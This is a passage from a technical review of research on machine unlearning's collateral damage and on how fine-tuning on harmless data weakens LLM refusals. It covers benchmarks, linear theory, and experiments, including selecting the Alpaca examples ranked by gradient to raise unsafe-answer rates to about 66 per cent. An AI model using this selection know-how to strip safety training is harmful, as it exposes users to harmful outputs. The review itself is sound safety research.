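The lost knowledge was hard to restore. When Ko and colleagues fine-tuned the LLMU model to imitate the original model's answers to the failing questions, its answers to nearby questions recovered fully, but it again gave harmful answers in 90 per cent of cases. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions brought back only 10 per cent of the harmful answers, but a new search found questions on which 65.5 per cent of answers got the lowest score. Ko and colleagues also added 600 of the failing questions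 to the retain set and unlearned the original model again. The average score on those questions rose only from 1.1 to 2.2, and another search found more failures.

### Damage at graded distances

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that does not select for failure. It starts from WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons.

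1. **Extract the topics.** A language model named the main topic of each question, such as *Bacillus anthracis*. This gave 584 seed topics.
2. **Find the neighbours.** For each seed topic, the team retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar text embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text).
3. **Write the questions.** The language model extracted facts from each article and turned them into five multiple-choice questions, for a total of 352,961 different questions.

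For the influenza B virus, the closest articles are about other kinds of influenza. Those ranked between 250 and 500 include ones on herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and those beyond 500 are unrelated, such as one on the database software Berkeley DB. Human raters comparing two articles picked the closer one 85 to 97 per cent of the time when it was among the ten closest and the other was distant, but did no better than chance when both were distant.

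The ripple effect at distance x is the average loss of accuracy on topics at that distance:

R(x) = average of (original model's accuracy − unlearned model's accuracy) over topics at distance x.

Rinberg and colleagues measured this curve for eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most near the seed topics, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth with ELM, which trains the model to imitate a model that lacks knowledge of the subject. GradDiff, which combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set, and TAR, which also trains the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge, reduced accuracy steeply at all distances. RR and PB&J, which act on internal representations, kept accuracy on distant topics close to the original model's.

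Unlearning lowered accuracy much more on the WMDP-Bio questions than on questions about the most closely related topics, so a method can fail to remove a subject and still damage unrelated ones.

The team then repeated the test with ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and with RMU on Zephyr-7B. For each method the curves were nearly identical across models, but they differed between methods on the same model, which suggests that the method causes the differences. The evidence is good for ELM, which was tested on four models, but weaker for RMU, which was tested on two. The other six methods were tested on only one model. The models also learned from similar text, so the curves could partly reflect how the subject matter is organised, which this comparison does not vary.

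The curves call for some caution at long distances because the models had unlearned dangerous biology as a whole, but Rinberg and colleagues computed distances separately for each seed topic. Their filtered data contain 2.72 million entries for 352,961 questions, so a question appears at about eight different distances on average. A question far from one seed topic may be close to another, so some of the damage measured at long distances may be damage to questions near the unlearned material. The repetition also smooths the curves. Using each question's distance to its nearest seed topic would avoid this problem.

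### Smooth averages with holes in them

Damage from unlearning can decline smoothly with distance from the unlearned material and still include isolated failures far away. RippleBench has about 2,700 questions at each rank. If accuracy at a distant rank is only 2 points lower than before unlearning, the model answers about 54 fewer questions correctly, and a search rewarded for finding failures will target those questions.

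The two studies' results also agree for shared and similar methods. Both tested RMU, and its holes cluster near the unlearned subject, as a curve that declines with distance would suggest. LLMU and GAKL left widely scattered holes, and they resemble GradDiff, which caused damage at every distance. But LLMU and GAKL were used to remove different material from a different model, and neither study measured how damage changed with distance in a model with scattered holes.

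RippleBench could also miss lost knowledge at any distance from the unlearned material because it uses only multiple-choice questions. A model may pick the right letter even if it can't write a sentence on the subject. After unlearning with RMU, a model lost only 1.1 points on MMLU, which is also multiple choice, but almost half of its written answers to questions on nearby topics got the lowest score.

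The damage may also depend on an answer's form rather than its topic. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reused the form of forgotten answers, such as step-by-step instructions or phrases like "fill A with B", in requests about cooking or gardening. After unlearning with RMU, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, scored 25.3 on a general test, slightly above its original 23.8, but the quality of its answers to these harmless requests fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10. Forgetting how to make weapons could likewise damage advice on catching butterflies, because both answers are instructions.

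You et al. tried to protect the common patterns by removing the strongest activation directions, taken from a frozen reference model, before computing the forgetting loss. They also added a second loss that trains the model on the harmless words of the forgotten answers. On LLaVA, answer quality recovered to 7.07 and the success rate of harmful requests fell from 65 per cent to zero. Shared directions could explain these results, although the extra loss may have contributed. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, however, the method raised the success rate of harmful requests from 17 to 80 per cent. You et al. think the protected directions in that model included its tendency to refuse.

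### What a linear model already predicts

Damage that declines with distance does not require any nonlinearity. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove this for linear regression, where the output on an input x is x · θ. Gradient ascent on one forgotten example x_f can move the weights only along x_f. If it moves them by c x_f in total, the output on a retained example x_q changes by c(x_q · x_f). The expected squared error on x_q, compared with that of a model retrained without x_f, then rises in proportion to

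(x_q · x_f)²,

apart from a remainder that shrinks as the dataset grows. For vectors of length 1 with cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the forgotten example, the damage is in the ratio 81 : 25 : 1. This is interference from shared directions, much like the overlap between keys in factual editing.

Dolgova and Stich ran their experiments on image classifiers. When a network unlearned the digit 9, its accuracy fell most on the digits whose internal representations were most similar to that of 9. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) and *GONE* (2026) report the same tendency in language models. In *GONE*, the probability of the right answer differed by 10 per cent between the retained facts whose representations were most similar to those of the forgotten facts and the retained facts whose representations were least similar.

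A linear model can also produce a different profile for each method. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, calculate how far an unlearned linear regression ends up from one retrained on the retain set alone. For GradDiff and one forgotten example, the gap in the output on an input x_a is

gap = (ρ/n) k_af e / (1 − (ρ/n) k_ff), with k_af = x_aᵀH_r⁻¹x_f.

Here n is the number of training examples, ρ is the weight on forgetting, e is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example, and H_r is the Hessian of the retained loss. The quantity k_ff is the same expression with x_f in both places. With gradient ascent alone, the gap depends on ordinary inner products and not on H_r, so the damage is distributed differently over the same data under the two methods.

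The formula even allows for holes, because H_r⁻¹ has the same effect as ROME's rescaling of keys, under which an edit affects rare patterns more than common ones. If two inputs are equally similar to the forgotten example, the output changes more for the one that lies in a direction that is rare in the retained data, because those data barely constrain it. A benchmark that sorts questions by similarity would group the two inputs together and average their results.

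Linear reasoning also explains why extra retained data may not close the holes. Dolgova and Stich consider a linear classifier that learns random labels for the forgotten examples and correct labels for the retained ones. In the limit, it agrees with a retrained model on every retained training example, but it can still be wrong on new inputs that overlap with the forgotten ones. Ko and colleagues' repairs failed in a similar way. New holes appeared beyond the protected questions, although results on the protected questions also stayed far from normal.

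### Predicting damage before unlearning

If the arrangement of the data largely determines the damage, the damage should be predictable before the model is changed. *PREUNLEARN* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) created 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten groups of related passages. It unlearned each set separately in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO (the forgetting part of NPOGD) and UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own predictions after making the forgotten words less likely.

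With gradient ascent on Llama, average perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages from the same group and 2.4 times on other groups. Accuracy on quiz questions about the passages fell by 9.3, 3.6 and 2.9 points respectively, so it dropped almost as much on unrelated topics as on related ones. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity much less, by at most 65 per cent even on the forget set.

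The quantity to predict was the share of the forgetting that leaks into another set of passages:

leakage = log(perplexity ratio on the other set) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set).

For the gradient-ascent averages above, leakage into other groups is about 0.54. Su and colleagues trained three kinds of regression model to predict leakage from 80 features of the two sets of passages, such as their lengths, vocabulary and the distance between their average embeddings. Computing these features doesn't require unlearning or gradients.

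The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Cross-validation left out each of nine groups in turn, and the final test used the tenth. Each final-test figure comes from the regression model that did best in cross-validation.

| | Llama, cross-validation | Llama, final test | Qwen, cross-validation | Qwen, final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
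| NPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

Picking the best regression model after seeing the final test gives higher figures, from 0.58 to 0.89, but an engineer couldn't do that in practice. The predictions still carry over to a new subject, and for UNDIAL they barely get worse.

A simpler baseline uses only the relation between the two sets' average embeddings. With this baseline, the rank correlation between predicted and actual leakage on Llama was 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO and 0.60 for UNDIAL. With all the features, it was 0.54, 0.56 and 0.59. The closeness of the average embeddings therefore accounts for much of the predictive power. However, Su and colleagues elsewhere report rank correlations of 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL in the same kind of cross-validation. These higher values fit the R² scores better, since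 an R² of 0.85 implies an ordinary correlation of at least 0.92. Because the reported correlations differ, the size of the gain over the baseline is uncertain.

The predictor also needs training data from 90 completed unlearning runs on the same model with the same method, so it would mainly help people who unlearn often. It predicts average damage to a set of passages, so it can't reveal damage to an individual passage. Zhao and colleagues' formula needs no earlier runs, because in linear regression an engineer can compute the gap from the original model alone.

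### Entanglement among the forgotten facts

Connections between facts also affect which of the targeted facts survive. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied this with facts about Harry Potter and about US senators. They linked people, places and things that appear together in the source texts, then scored the entanglement of each question as

Σ (times the question names an entity) × 0.85^(links from that entity to the nearest central one).

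In four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights, more entangled questions were easier to answer before unlearning, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After WHP, which trains the model to give generic continuations, the correlations fell to 0.16–0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs, they became negative for every model and both subjects, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25.

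Shah and colleagues suggest that an entangled fact shares weights with many other forgotten facts, so ascent on each of those facts damages it again. A linear model can show the same reversal. If training on fact j raises the score of fact i by k_ij, then learning all the facts gives fact i a score of Σ_j k_ij, and unlearning them all with strength c leaves (1 − c)Σ_j k_ij. If the sum is 3 for an entangled fact and 1 for an isolated one, then c = 0.5 leaves scores of 1.5 and 0.5, while c = 1.5 leaves −1.5 and −0.5, making the entangled fact the weaker one. But unlearning strength can't be the whole explanation, because the models still recalled 14.8 per cent of the Harry Potter facts after WHP and 13.1 per cent after gradient ascent.

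To test for a causal effect, the team reworded questions to name more or fewer connected entities. After gradient ascent, raising the entanglement score lowered recall from 0.13 to 0.04, and lowering it raised recall from 0.37 to 0.62. Both changes are in the expected direction, but before the rewording, models answered the high-scoring questions more often than the low-scoring ones, which is the opposite of what the negative correlation implies. Rewording also changes the hints in a question but not the stored fact, so the test doesn't settle how unlearning affects the weights.

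A predictor based on entanglement, method, model size, subject and wording ranked a question the unlearned model answered correctly above one it did not in 80 to 83 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its accuracy of 76 to 78 per cent is less impressive, because the unlearned models recalled only 13 to 31 per cent of the facts on average, so always predicting failure would be right for 69 to 87 per cent of their answers.

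### Signs of a nonlinear response

The best candidate for a nonlinear effect is a sudden drop in the average score on nearby questions during one of Ko and colleagues' LLMU runs. Between steps 400 and 600, the share of harmful answers fell from 54 to 4 per cent, while the score on nearby questions hardly changed, from 7.2 to 7.0. By step 740 the harmful answers had disappeared, but the score on nearby questions had dropped to 3.4, which extrapolating from the earlier steps would not have predicted.

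However, gradient ascent can accelerate like this even in a linear model. With a squared loss, each step multiplies the error on a forgotten example by 1 + η‖x_f‖², where η is the learning rate. If that factor is 1.01, the error quadruples between steps 600 and 740. Text generation also has a threshold when the model picks the top-scoring word. If the right word leads a wrong one by 0.3, a shift of 0.2 toward the wrong word changes nothing, but a shift of 0.4 changes the answer and everything the model writes after it. Gibberish can therefore appear abruptly even if each word's score is linear in the weights.

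Researchers could separate the two explanations by using the gradients at the original weights and the weight change from unlearning to predict how the word scores should change on the failing questions. They could then compare this prediction with the actual change. A close match would point to shared directions, and a large gap would point to a nonlinear response. Ko, Rinberg, Su and their colleagues measured only answers and perplexity, so their results fit either explanation.

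## Harmless fine-tuning that weakens refusals

Training a model on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, even though nothing in the data concerns such requests. Shared directions and a nonlinear response are again rival explanations.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 refusals, after which it gave no unsafe answers on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. They then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the model gave unsafe answers to 59.6 per cent of the requests. With 100 examples from Dolly, a dataset of the same kind, the figure was 64.5 per cent. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety in models that process audio.

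The effect depends heavily on the model and the training. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA with the settings that gave the best accuracy on a particular task, such as science questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 5.1 per cent of requests before fine-tuning and to between 3.6 and 7.8 per cent afterwards, depending on the task. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 27.0 per cent to between 5 and 14 per cent after training on three of the four tasks. After training on the fourth, a multiple-choice test, it rose to 48.7 per cent, but the model then tended to answer harmful requests with single letters, many of which the automated judge counted as unsafe.

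### Gradient conflict

The usual explanation is first-order. If a harmless example's gradient points the same way as a harmful answer's, training on the example also makes the harmful answer more likely.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave no harmful answers before fine-tuning. They ranked Alpaca examples by how much the first-order approximation predicted that training on each would favour harmful answers over refusals of the same requests. After fine-tuning on the 100 highest-ranked examples, the model gave harmful answers to 66.5 per cent of requests, compared with 13.0 per cent for 100 random examples and 3.8 per cent for the 100 lowest-ranked. Gradients computed before fine-tuning thus predicted much of the difference between examples, which suggests shared directions.

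The comparison with refusals was essential. When He and colleagues ranked the examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, the lowest-ranked led to harmful answers slightly more often than the highest-ranked, in 53.1 against 46.6 per cent of cases. This is probably because the model's choice depends on the difference between its scores for harmful answers and for refusals. If an example makes harmful answers less likely but reduces the likelihood of refusals even more, the model complies more often. On Dolly, even the ranking that included refusals didn't find safer examples. The lowest-ranked led to harmful answers in 17.5 per cent of cases, compared with 8.2 per cent for random examples.

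To test whether conflict is necessary for weakening refusals, Guo and colleagues ranked examples in two ways, by their similarity to harmful answers and by how unusual their gradients were. If conflict were the whole cause, fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked examples should leave refusals intact. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples.

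| Starting model | Lowest-ranked, similarity to harmful answers | Lowest-ranked, unusual gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.7 | 66.7 | 76.2 |
| After training on 256 refusals | 54.2 | 61.8 | 83.0 |
| After training on about 10,000 refusals | 54.6 | 70.6 | 63.4 |

They conclude that conflict affects how bad the damage is, but that ordinary drift of the weights is enough to cause it. The test is weaker than it looks because its first ranking leaves out the refusals. The same kind of ranking failed for He and colleagues, whose lowest-ranked Alpaca examples produced almost the same figure. Examples chosen by a ranking that included refusals might have done far less harm.

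The task and safety gradients can also conflict during training. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that their inner product is negative in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps, and defences such as *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) remove the conflicting part of the task step. But two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions have a negative inner product half the time even though they are almost orthogonal, so the sign alone is a poor guide to the size of the damage.

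### A path that bends

In February 2026, Springer and colleagues released a theory of what happens when the fine-tuning gradient initially has little overlap with the sensitive subspace. Let θ₀ be the safety-tuned weights, F the Fisher matrix for the safety behaviour at θ₀, and P the projection onto F's d sharpest directions. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, so ∇g is the Hessian of that loss. Their alignment instability condition has three parts.

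1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** Each of the d sharpest directions has an eigenvalue of at least λ, and the remaining eigenvalues of F add up to at most ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The part of the gradient inside the sensitive subspace is small, ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace, with ‖F^(1/2)P(∇g)g‖ ≥ γ.

The third condition refers to the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, whereas the first refers to that of the safety behaviour. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the weights after a time t are

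θ(t) = θ₀ − tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + terms of order t³.

The first-order term −tg almost disappears under the projection P, but the second-order term does not. Springer and colleagues prove that the drift into the sensitive subspace, weighted by the curvature there, is at least

(γ/2)t² − √λ₁ εt − terms of order t³,

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F. Since the safety loss is about half the square of this drift, they conclude that it grows at least as fast as t⁴. If the gradient overlaps with the sensitive subspace from the start, the drift grows as t and the safety loss as t².

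A model with two weights, a and s, shows the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be −a − 0.5as and the safety loss 50s², and start at the origin. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so training first moves along a, to which the safety loss is indifferent. But once a is positive, the fine-tuning loss also slopes down along s. The exact path is

a = 2 sinh(t/2), s = 2 cosh(t/2) − 2,

so s is close to t²/4 at first. The safety loss is about 0.0003 at t = 0.1 and 3.3 at t = 1. Training for ten times as long multiplies it by about ten thousand. Springer and colleagues suggest that the apparently sudden collapse of refusals in experiments is a smooth curve of this kind.

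The vector (∇g)g is also the gradient of ½‖g‖², so the path bends towards places where the fine-tuning loss is steeper and the task is quicker to learn. In the example, each increase in a reduces the fine-tuning loss by more when s is larger.

Even a small initial overlap can hide the effect. If we add −0.05s to the fine-tuning loss, the gradient at the origin is still about 3 degrees from orthogonal to s. But s is now about 0.05t + 0.25t², so the first-order term is larger than the second-order term until t = 0.2. At t = 0.1, the safety loss is nine times what it was without the overlap.

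### Gaps in the proof

The t⁴ law does not follow from the three conditions. In the proof, the safety loss is at least half the squared drift minus a remainder that can be as large as the cube of the distance moved. The distance grows as t, so the remainder can grow as t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. The appendices keep the same remainder.

The remainder matters because the model's own second derivatives contribute as much as the bend in the path. Suppose the safety loss is ½f², where the safety output f is zero at the start and its gradient is orthogonal to g. After a short time,

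f ≈ (t²/2)[∇f · (∇g)g + gᵀ(∇²f)g].

The first term is the bend that Springer and colleagues describe. The second comes from the curvature of the safety output along the direction of training, and it can strengthen or cancel the first.

In the example, f is 10s. If we change it to 10(s − a²/4), all three conditions still hold, because the new term has zero slope at the origin. But s is close to a²/4 along the path, so the two effects cancel. The safety loss then grows as t⁸ and is only 0.013 at t = 1. With 10(s + a²/4), the effects reinforce each other, and the loss at t = 1 is 13.9. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a real model, so it is still reasonable to expect t⁴ growth when the initial overlap is zero. That growth isn't inevitable, though, and we can't predict how much safety is lost from the coupling γ alone.

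An appendix allows the sensitive subspace to rotate during training, but only as a correction that must stay smaller than the coupling. Guo and colleagues' measurements, discussed below, suggest that the safety curvature can change greatly in a short training run.

The theorem also concerns training without projection. In the original example, if the engineer deletes the s component at every step, s stays at zero and so does the safety loss. Learning is slower, and by t = 1 the fine-tuning loss has fallen by 1.00 instead of 1.18. Springer and colleagues argue that the path will bend back into sensitive regions unless the engineer keeps updating the projection. But a fixed projection applied at every step already removes all the drift into a fixed subspace.

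A fixed projection can't remove the change in f that comes from f's curvature. With f = 10(s − a²/4), deleting the s component at every step raises the safety loss at t = 1 from 0.013 to 3.1, because it removes the movement that was cancelling the curvature's effect. Recomputing the gradient of f at each small step and projecting against it would keep the loss close to zero. The theorem is therefore a good argument against checking orthogonality once and then training freely. Its force against defences that project throughout training depends on whether they keep the protected directions up to date.

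### Overlap measured after training

Springer and colleagues tested the first condition and the link between overlap and damage, but not the coupling or the t⁴ rate. To test for low rank, they computed gradients on 100 safe answers for each weight matrix and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The eigenvalues of the resulting Fisher matrix fell steeply in every layer. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was certain, but the steep fall among those 100 is evidence of low rank.

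They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. Another language model scored the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
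| 100 random Alpaca examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

He and colleagues had selected the highest-ranked Alpaca examples using Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two advice datasets contain bad advice, so they are not harmless in the sense used in the puzzle.

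Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but the Llama LoRA runs are an exception. Fine-tuning Llama on summaries or mathematics left the harmfulness score at 1.10, and the two Alpaca sets raised it only to 1.31 and 1.18. LoRA fine-tuning on mathematics raised Qwen's score to 3.63. A theory that makes the loss of safety inevitable has to explain why the same mathematics data did so much damage to Qwen but none to Llama. The coupling could differ between the two models, but nobody measured it.

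To relate damage to geometry, the team computed dᵀFd for each finished weight change d, again in compressed form. With full fine-tuning, this overlap score was much higher for the harmful answers and the bad advice than for the harmless datasets. The score tracked damage less well for harmless data. The highest-ranked Alpaca examples raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, but their scores did not clearly differ from those of the harmless datasets. For Qwen, the mathematics problems had low overlap but did almost as much harm as the bad advice.

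With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, or that its constrained updates make curvature coupling more important. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested directly. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a high score can come from a long update as well as from one that points in sensitive directions.

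The score is calculated from the finished weights, so it can't show whether an update overlapped with the sensitive subspace from the start or turned towards it later. The team thought the coupling would take too much computation to measure. But it requires only Hessian-vector products, which UNO, the unlearning method that trains gradients to be orthogonal, computed at every step in image models.

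### How refusals fall during training

The rate at which safety declines could distinguish the two regimes. While the safety loss is still small, doubling the training time should multiply it by about 4 if the gradient overlapped with the sensitive subspace from the start, and by about 16 if the training path had to curve into that subspace. Springer and colleagues did not report this measurement.

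In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. They measured how far this harmless training moved the weights along a "danger" direction, the task vector of a model fine-tuned on unsafe answers. The weights moved quickly at first, from 0 to 6.0 along this direction, while a safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1.0.

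A drift that grows as t² would start slowly and speed up. The movement that Wang and colleagues saw started quickly and slowed down, which suggests a first-order overlap from the beginning. This test is imperfect because one danger direction is not the same as the sensitive subspace, and a learning rate that falls during training would also slow the movement.

The late collapse of the safety score looks more like a nonlinear response. Wang and colleagues think the weights left a basin in which refusals are stable. This agrees with the flat regions and sudden drops that Chen and colleagues found when they moved weights in various directions. But a safety score can collapse late even if the gradients of the model's word scores never change.

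Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive such an account. They assume that the inner products between the gradients of different prompts stay roughly stable, as in the neural tangent kernel. Let p be the probability of a safe answer to a harmful request. In their formula, each training step changes p in proportion to p(1 − p) times the sum of two forces, which in the simplest case are

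rebound = −p Σ(q₊)² + (1 − p) Σ(q₋)²

drive = Σ(q₊ − q₋)r.

Here q₊ and q₋ are the probabilities of each next word among safe and unsafe answers, r is the probability of that word in the training data, and the sums run over all words. The drive is negative if the training data resemble the unsafe answers more than the safe ones, as when ordinary helpful answers open the same way as compliance with a harmful request. The rebound is strongly negative if the model refuses almost always and in almost the same words. Suppose that p = 0.99 and that unsafe answers open with ten different words equally often. The rebound is then −0.99 if every refusal opens with the same word, but −0.10 if refusals also open with ten different words.

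The factor p(1 − p) explains why the decline can look sudden. If the sum of the forces stays constant, the log-odds of refusing fall at a steady rate. A model that refuses 99 per cent of requests has log-odds of 4.6. When the log-odds have fallen halfway to zero, it still refuses 91 per cent, and the second half of the fall takes it to 50 per cent. The decline can therefore look sudden without any curvature in the fine-tuning loss or bend in the path. This explanation assumes that the kernel stays stable, and the evidence for that comes from fairly short training runs.

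Longer training doesn't always make a model less safe. In the LoRA experiments of Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmful answers generally became more common in the first one or two passes through the data and then less common again. Both 8-billion-weight models ended up giving harmful answers about as often as they had before training. A law about the onset of damage doesn't cover this recovery, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues consider its cause unclear. The result also depends on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

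### Curvature that falls and returns

Guo and colleagues examined the curvature of the safety behaviour rather than that of the fine-tuning loss. They took 100 harmful requests from the refusal training data and computed an empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, with the refusals as the correct answers. They used the largest eigenvalue to measure sharpness.

Training on about 10,000 refusals reduced this sharpness roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it by a factor of 11.2 in the last layer's feed-forward output matrix. For comparison, the team trained the model on science questions and measured the sharpness of that ability in the same way. Fine-tuning on the same 100 examples raised that sharpness by a factor of only 1.2 in the last layer.

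From this they infer that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. When they decoded the model's internal vectors layer by layer, the score for refusing still rose in the later layers, but the score for complying rose earlier and higher.

They also copied internal vectors from the safe model into the damaged one. Copying the final layer's output at the first word of the answer restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing. But copying this vector would restore the preference wherever the damage had arisen, because only a normalisation step and one matrix lie between it and the choice of the first word. The smaller effects of copying from earlier layers are better evidence for a change late in the network, though after those copies the later layers can still use the damaged model's vectors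 for the other words in the prompt.

If sharpness causes the loss of refusals, limiting sharpness should help preserve them. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and ASAM, an optimiser that favours flat regions of the loss. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca, for the models that had trained on about 10,000 refusals. MMLU scores are in brackets. Before fine-tuning, they were 63.1 for Llama and 73.7 for Qwen.

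| | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 | Qwen2.5-7B, 100 examples | Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6 (47.2) | 67.6 (27.6) | 67.5 (68.7) | 57.6 (48.5) |
| ASAM | 42.1 (53.2) | 49.4 (35.8) | 24.5 (72.6) | 34.2 (62.8) |
| LoRA | 11.0 (65.3) | 31.2 (63.2) | 2.5 (73.8) | 16.7 (70.5) |

Both methods reduced the damage to refusals, but they also reduced the damage to general knowledge, so they may have helped mainly by changing the model less rather than by keeping one part of it flat. LoRA did much better than ASAM, even though only ASAM seeks flatness.

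The table shows that refusals were far more fragile than other abilities in Qwen, but only somewhat more fragile in Llama. After 100 examples, Qwen lost 5 points on MMLU and Llama lost 16. Guessing gives a score of 25, so Llama lost about 42 per cent of its MMLU score above chance, compared with 60 per cent of its refusals. After 5,000 examples, Llama's MMLU score was close to guessing, so the fine-tuning had damaged more than its refusals.

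### Restoring refusals with a few examples

Training on 10 safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Without further training, starting each answer with a fixed apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the Llama model trained on about 10,000 refusals, and from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the one trained on 256. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that a single safe example restored safety even after fine-tuning on harmful data, and that the gradients of safe answers lie in few directions.

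These results suggest that fine-tuning does not erase what the model needs to refuse. They also fit a purely linear account. If the damage is a shift along a few directions, and every refusal has a gradient along those directions, training on a few refusals is enough to push the weights back. Huang and colleagues instead predict quick recovery because earlier safety training leaves the model's safe and unsafe answers more distinct, so new safety examples have a stronger effect the second time. They found this faster return in experiments on safety and on the tone of text.

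Part of the recovery might also come from the repaired models refusing more requests of every kind. Guo and colleagues checked that these models mostly kept their scores on general tests, but they do not report how often the models refused harmless requests.

### Whether safety training leaves sharp or flat curvature

Springer and colleagues and Guo and colleagues agree that the sensitivity of refusals is concentrated in a few directions. Before the extra refusal training, Guo and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue in each matrix made up on average 49 per cent of the sum of the top 64 for refusals, compared with 27 per cent for science questions. Both teams also hold that the gradient at the starting point is not enough to judge whether fine-tuning is safe.

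In Springer and colleagues' theory, the loss around a safety-tuned model curves sharply in a few directions, and fine-tuning moves the weights along them. Guo and colleagues instead find that safety training flattens these directions and that the sharpness returns during fine-tuning. If the flattening is real, the quadratic formula predicts strong protection, because a hundredfold drop in curvature lets the weights move ten times as far for the same safety loss. Yet after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the flattened Llama model gave unsafe answers to 59.6 per cent of requests, compared with 75.4 per cent for the model without the extra refusal training.

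Part of the flattening may come from how Guo and colleagues measured it. They used an empirical Fisher matrix, which shrinks whenever a model fits its targets better, and computed it on refusals the model had been trained on. Suppose a single score determines the probability p of refusing. With refusals as the targets, the empirical value is (1 − p)², while the true Fisher value is p(1 − p). If training raises p from 0.5 to 0.95, the empirical value falls a hundredfold but the true one only about fivefold. If fine-tuning then lowers p to 0.833, the empirical value rises by a factor of 11.2 and the true one by a factor of 2.9.

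On this reading, the returning sharpness would be a symptom of weaker refusals rather than their cause, and we can't distinguish the two from measurements taken only before and after fine-tuning. But a worse fit is unlikely to be the full explanation, because it would tend to enlarge the gradients in every layer, whereas sharpness kept falling in the middle layers and rose only near the output.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed the shape of the loss on harmful content by only 1.46 per cent, compared with 20.37 per cent for general data. That comparison covers a small slice of the loss along chosen directions, so it could easily miss a sharp change in one matrix of the last layer. Repeating the measurements with answers the model generates, as the true Fisher matrix requires, would show how much of the flattening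 and re-sharpening is real.

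## Attempts to separate safety from other abilities by projection

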